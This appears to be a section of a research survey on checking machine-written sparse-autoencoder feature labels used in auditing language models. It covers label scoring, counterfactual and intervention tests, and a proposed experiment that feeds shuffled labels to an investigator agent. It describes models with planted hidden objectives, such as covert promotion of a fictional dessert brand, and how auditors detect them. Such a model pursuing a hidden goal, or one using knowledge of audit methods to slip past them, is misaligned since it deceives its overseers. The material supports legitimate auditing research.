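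For each feature, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reads 10 passages, spread across the range of activation strengths, and writes a description of at most 20 words. The same model then uses the description to sort 50 passages into bands by how strongly it guesses the feature is active on each one. The score is the rank correlation between the guessed and true bands, which is 1 if the order is perfect and around 0 if the description doesn't help.

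The researchers scored the features of ordinary Gemma 2 2B at four layers, 65,536 in all, on academic peer reviews. About 34% passed a cut-off of 0.7, and 8% passed a cut-off of 0.85. Labels near a cut-off can pass or fail by chance. With 50 passages, the standard error of a correlation around 0.7 is about 0.07, so a label with a true score of 0.65 would pass the 0.7 cut-off roughly a quarter of the time.

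To test whether the descriptions were right about the detector, they compared two ways of removing a feature. They first set the feature to zero and measured how much the detector's output changed. Then they gave Gemini the description, asked it to rewrite the document so that only the described property disappeared, and measured the change again. If the description is accurate, the two changes should be similar. The table shows how closely the changes matched for 124 features that had passed the 0.7 cut-off.

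| Score of the description | Features | Correlation between the two changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.700–0.707 | 44 | 0.778 |
| 0.707–0.719 | 20 | 0.791 |
| 0.719–0.750 | 31 | 0.825 |
| 0.750–0.866 | 29 | 0.871 |

Dugan and colleagues take the rise as a sign that better-scoring descriptions are more accurate. Each row has so few features that the difference between the first and last rows could easily be chance. A broader comparison is more convincing. Keeping only features that scored above 0.7 raised the correlation in all six combinations of dataset and SAE, by 0.02 to 0.11.

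Scoring takes much less compute than the rewriting test, which used about 330 rewritten documents per feature. The 50 passages used for scoring contain about 2,000 tokens per feature, and the developer of a dictionary has to score each label only once.

A label can score highly and still be too broad, as with EleutherAI's "stop" feature. To see how common this was, Dugan and colleagues ran an informal test in which language models turned some of the descriptions into regular expressions, search patterns that a program can match exactly. About half of the patterns matched the feature's activity almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. An agent with access to the feature's activations could repeat this test with little compute, but only for labels about particular words or punctuation.

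A high score is also weak evidence that the feature is a real unit of the model's computation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Even an accurate label doesn't help an auditor if the target model doesn't use the feature.

The largest risk in an audit is that the cut-off removes the feature along with its label. The text detector could tolerate this because many features carry overlapping information. On one test of unfamiliar text, its F1 score barely changed for two of the three versions, although it fell from 88.9 to 80.9 for the third. But a hidden behaviour may depend on only one or two features, and these may score badly because their effect is on the model's output, like the feature in Gemma 2 9B that promotes words about reputation. When a description scores low, an agent should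 therefore read the examples instead of ignoring the feature.

### Refuting a label by experiment

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) treat every machine-written feature name as a hypothesis. They train one SAE-like dictionary on several models at once and label its features, so that auditors can reuse the labels. To audit a new model, they fit only a linear map from the features to that model's activations. However, one bad label could mislead every later audit.

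They propose three kinds of test for a name, which feature 4117 can illustrate. Suppose its label is "entitlements that have expired".

- A held-out test uses new passages, such as one about a lapsed gym membership, to see whether the label predicts the feature's activity.
- A counterfactual test compares two prompts that differ only in the property named, such as a warranty that ended last week and one that ends next year.
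- An intervention removes or adds the feature while the chatbot answers a question about a refund, to see whether the answer changes.

If the feature passes the first two tests but the intervention changes nothing, the label is right about the text, but the feature probably plays little part in the lie. For this reason, Wu and Che don't count a feature as evidence about the target just because it is active on a prompt. They also require at least one further sign that it matters, which can be a substantial weight in the target under the fitted map, activity that follows the behaviour in question, or an effect from an intervention.

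One of their own labels shows why labels need testing. It reads "Creative professions and design-related fields, tools, and artifacts", and in the three examples shown with it, the feature is most active on "designed", "designers" and "Sketch". These examples can't settle whether the feature responds to creative work in general or only to words about design. Testing it on sentences about composers and poets would help.

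Wu and Che tested their method by planting three objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, in versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained a second small dictionary on what the shared dictionary failed to reconstruct, and ranked its features by how much more active they were on transcripts that showed the objective than on controls. A feature related to the objective ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best such feature from an ordinary SAE trained on the target ranked 12th on average. The features were easy to name in this case because the examples contained phrases such as "signature mousse cakes".

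The researchers then subtracted the top six features while the model wrote its answers. The share of answers that showed the planted objective fell from 100% to 59% at a strength of 14, to 5% at 15 and to zero at 16. This is good evidence that the six features matter to the behaviour, but weaker evidence that any one of them is named correctly. Wu and Che warn that such interventions can make answers generic, and a model that gives generic answers would also stop recommending mousse. The controls can't rule this out, because they were scored only on how often they showed the objective, and they never did. A more direct test of a feature's name would be to add that feature alone to answers about something else and see whether mousse appears.

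The audit was also easier than a real one, since the researchers knew which prompts would bring out each objective. They don't report how many feature names their tests rejected, so the study supports the procedure but doesn't show how often it catches a false label. The procedure needed about 53,000 tokens and 360 transcripts for each target, compared with 400 million tokens to train a new SAE. The procedure's figures exclude building the shared dictionary and checking the new features, which have no existing labels to reuse.

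An experiment is more likely to refute a false label if the agent chooses its negative cases well. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) looks for hard negatives, which are sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. For example, if a sentence about a coupon that is valid until Christmas left feature 4117 inactive, that would count against the false label "discount codes and promotions". The agent can then revise the label and test it again. The method requires searching for similar sentences, and it can only use differences that appear in the text it searches.

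Labels for abstract behaviour need a different counterexample, one that contains the usual cues without the behaviour. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, study features that are called "reasoning" features because they are more active on reasoning than on other text. Such features may respond only to cues that often accompany reasoning. The researchers test this by injecting tokens and by having a language model help look for counterexamples. If a few typical words activate the feature in text without reasoning, the label is wrong. An auditor should be just as careful with "deception", since a feature that responds to the word "secretly" would be active on many innocent passages.

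Experiments introduce their own errors. In the rewriting test by Dugan and colleagues, one feature had the label "punctuation marks like periods and apostrophes". Gemini couldn't remove the punctuation without damaging the text, so the feature's activity changed by only 1% of its usual level, while other active features changed by 22% on average. The detector's output also moved in the opposite direction from when the feature was set to zero. An agent that looked only at the output might have rejected an accurate label. It should first check that its edit changed the intended feature.

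An agent that keeps testing until the result looks convincing will also fool itself. If a feature has no effect and the agent applies an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of prompts, it will find an "effect" about 14% of the time. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, avoids this by keeping a running measure of evidence, $E_t$, which is updated after each comparison between the model with and without the feature. If the feature isn't necessary for the result, the probability that $E_t$ ever gets large is limited:

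$$P\left(\text{there is a } t \text{ with } E_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the agent can stop as soon as $E_t$ reaches 20, and the risk of a false alarm stays at 5% or less however often it checks. The method also limits the share of discoveries that are false when an agent tests many related features. But it tests whether the feature is necessary, and a necessary feature can still have a false label.

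The best evidence that an agent can show a label is wrong comes from systems that write labels, such as InterpAgent. An auditing agent, however, has to identify a label as doubtful before testing it.

### Giving an agent false labels on purpose

The most direct way to measure that suspicion is to corrupt some labels, give them to an investigator agent and record what it does. The audits by Sheshadri and colleagues and the counterfactual tests by Karvonen and colleagues used unaltered labels. Comparing true with shuffled labels on the *AuditBench* targets would show whether the agent's success depends on the labels. Testing whether it notices the false ones would require two more groups of runs and a record of its checks.

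| Group | What the agent reads | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | Labels that people have checked against each feature | The best result that labels can give |
| Half shuffled | Half of the features have another feature's label | Whether the agent can tell true labels from false ones |
| Fully shuffled | Every feature has another feature's label | How much false labels hurt |
| No labels | Feature numbers only | The result without any help from labels |

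Only the labels should differ between groups, and the replacement labels have to come from elsewhere in the dictionary. If researchers shuffled labels only within the agent's list, a tool like the one in *AuditBench* would return the same phrases in a different order, and the agent would lose hardly any information.

Labels drawn at random would often be easy to spot, since a label about Romance grammar looks out of place when the question is about an AI's goals. Real errors are usually more plausible. A harder version of the test would give each feature the label of another feature with a similar direction, so that "entitlements that have expired" might become "discount codes and promotions".

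Researchers should measure whether the agent succeeds in naming the planted behaviour, how often it checks a feature by looking up its examples or running an experiment on it, and what share of the false labels it rejects. The tool logs will show the checks. To measure the share of false labels rejected, researchers need to question the agent, and they should do so only after it has submitted its answer, because asking earlier would reveal that some labels may be false.

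The rejection rate for false labels means little without the rate for true ones. An agent that rejects 60% of false labels and 55% of true ones is rejecting labels largely regardless of whether they are true. If it rejected only 5% of the true ones, it could tell the two apart. Only the half-shuffled group can show this, because it contains both kinds. Success rates also need to be compared with the rate when the agent has no labels. If the agent does worse with fully shuffled labels than with none, false labels are misleading it. If it does equally well with true and shuffled labels, and better than with none, the labels may be prompting it to try more ideas.

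The number of runs depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. Suppose the agent succeeds in 50% of runs with true labels and 25% with fully shuffled ones. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of runs needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

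where $p_1 = 0.5$, $p_2 = 0.25$ and $\bar{p} = 0.375$ is their average. The top of the fraction is $(1.342 + 0.556)^2 \approx 3.60$ and the bottom is 0.0625, which gives about 58 runs. Halving the difference would require roughly four times as many.

This calculation treats runs as independent, but runs on the same target tend to succeed or fail together. Each group should therefore have the same number of runs on each of several targets. Labels should have a realistic chance of helping on these targets, as on the document-trained Anti-AI Regulation model, where the SAE tool helped most clearly.

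The experiment could also separate the three abilities by running three versions. The agent would see only the labels in the first, could also read activating examples in the second, and could also measure a feature's activity on its own sentences and steer with it in the third. If it rejected false labels only in the third version, examples alone would not be enough to detect them. With four groups of 58 runs in each version, the experiment would take 696 runs, about 6% of the number in *AuditBench*.
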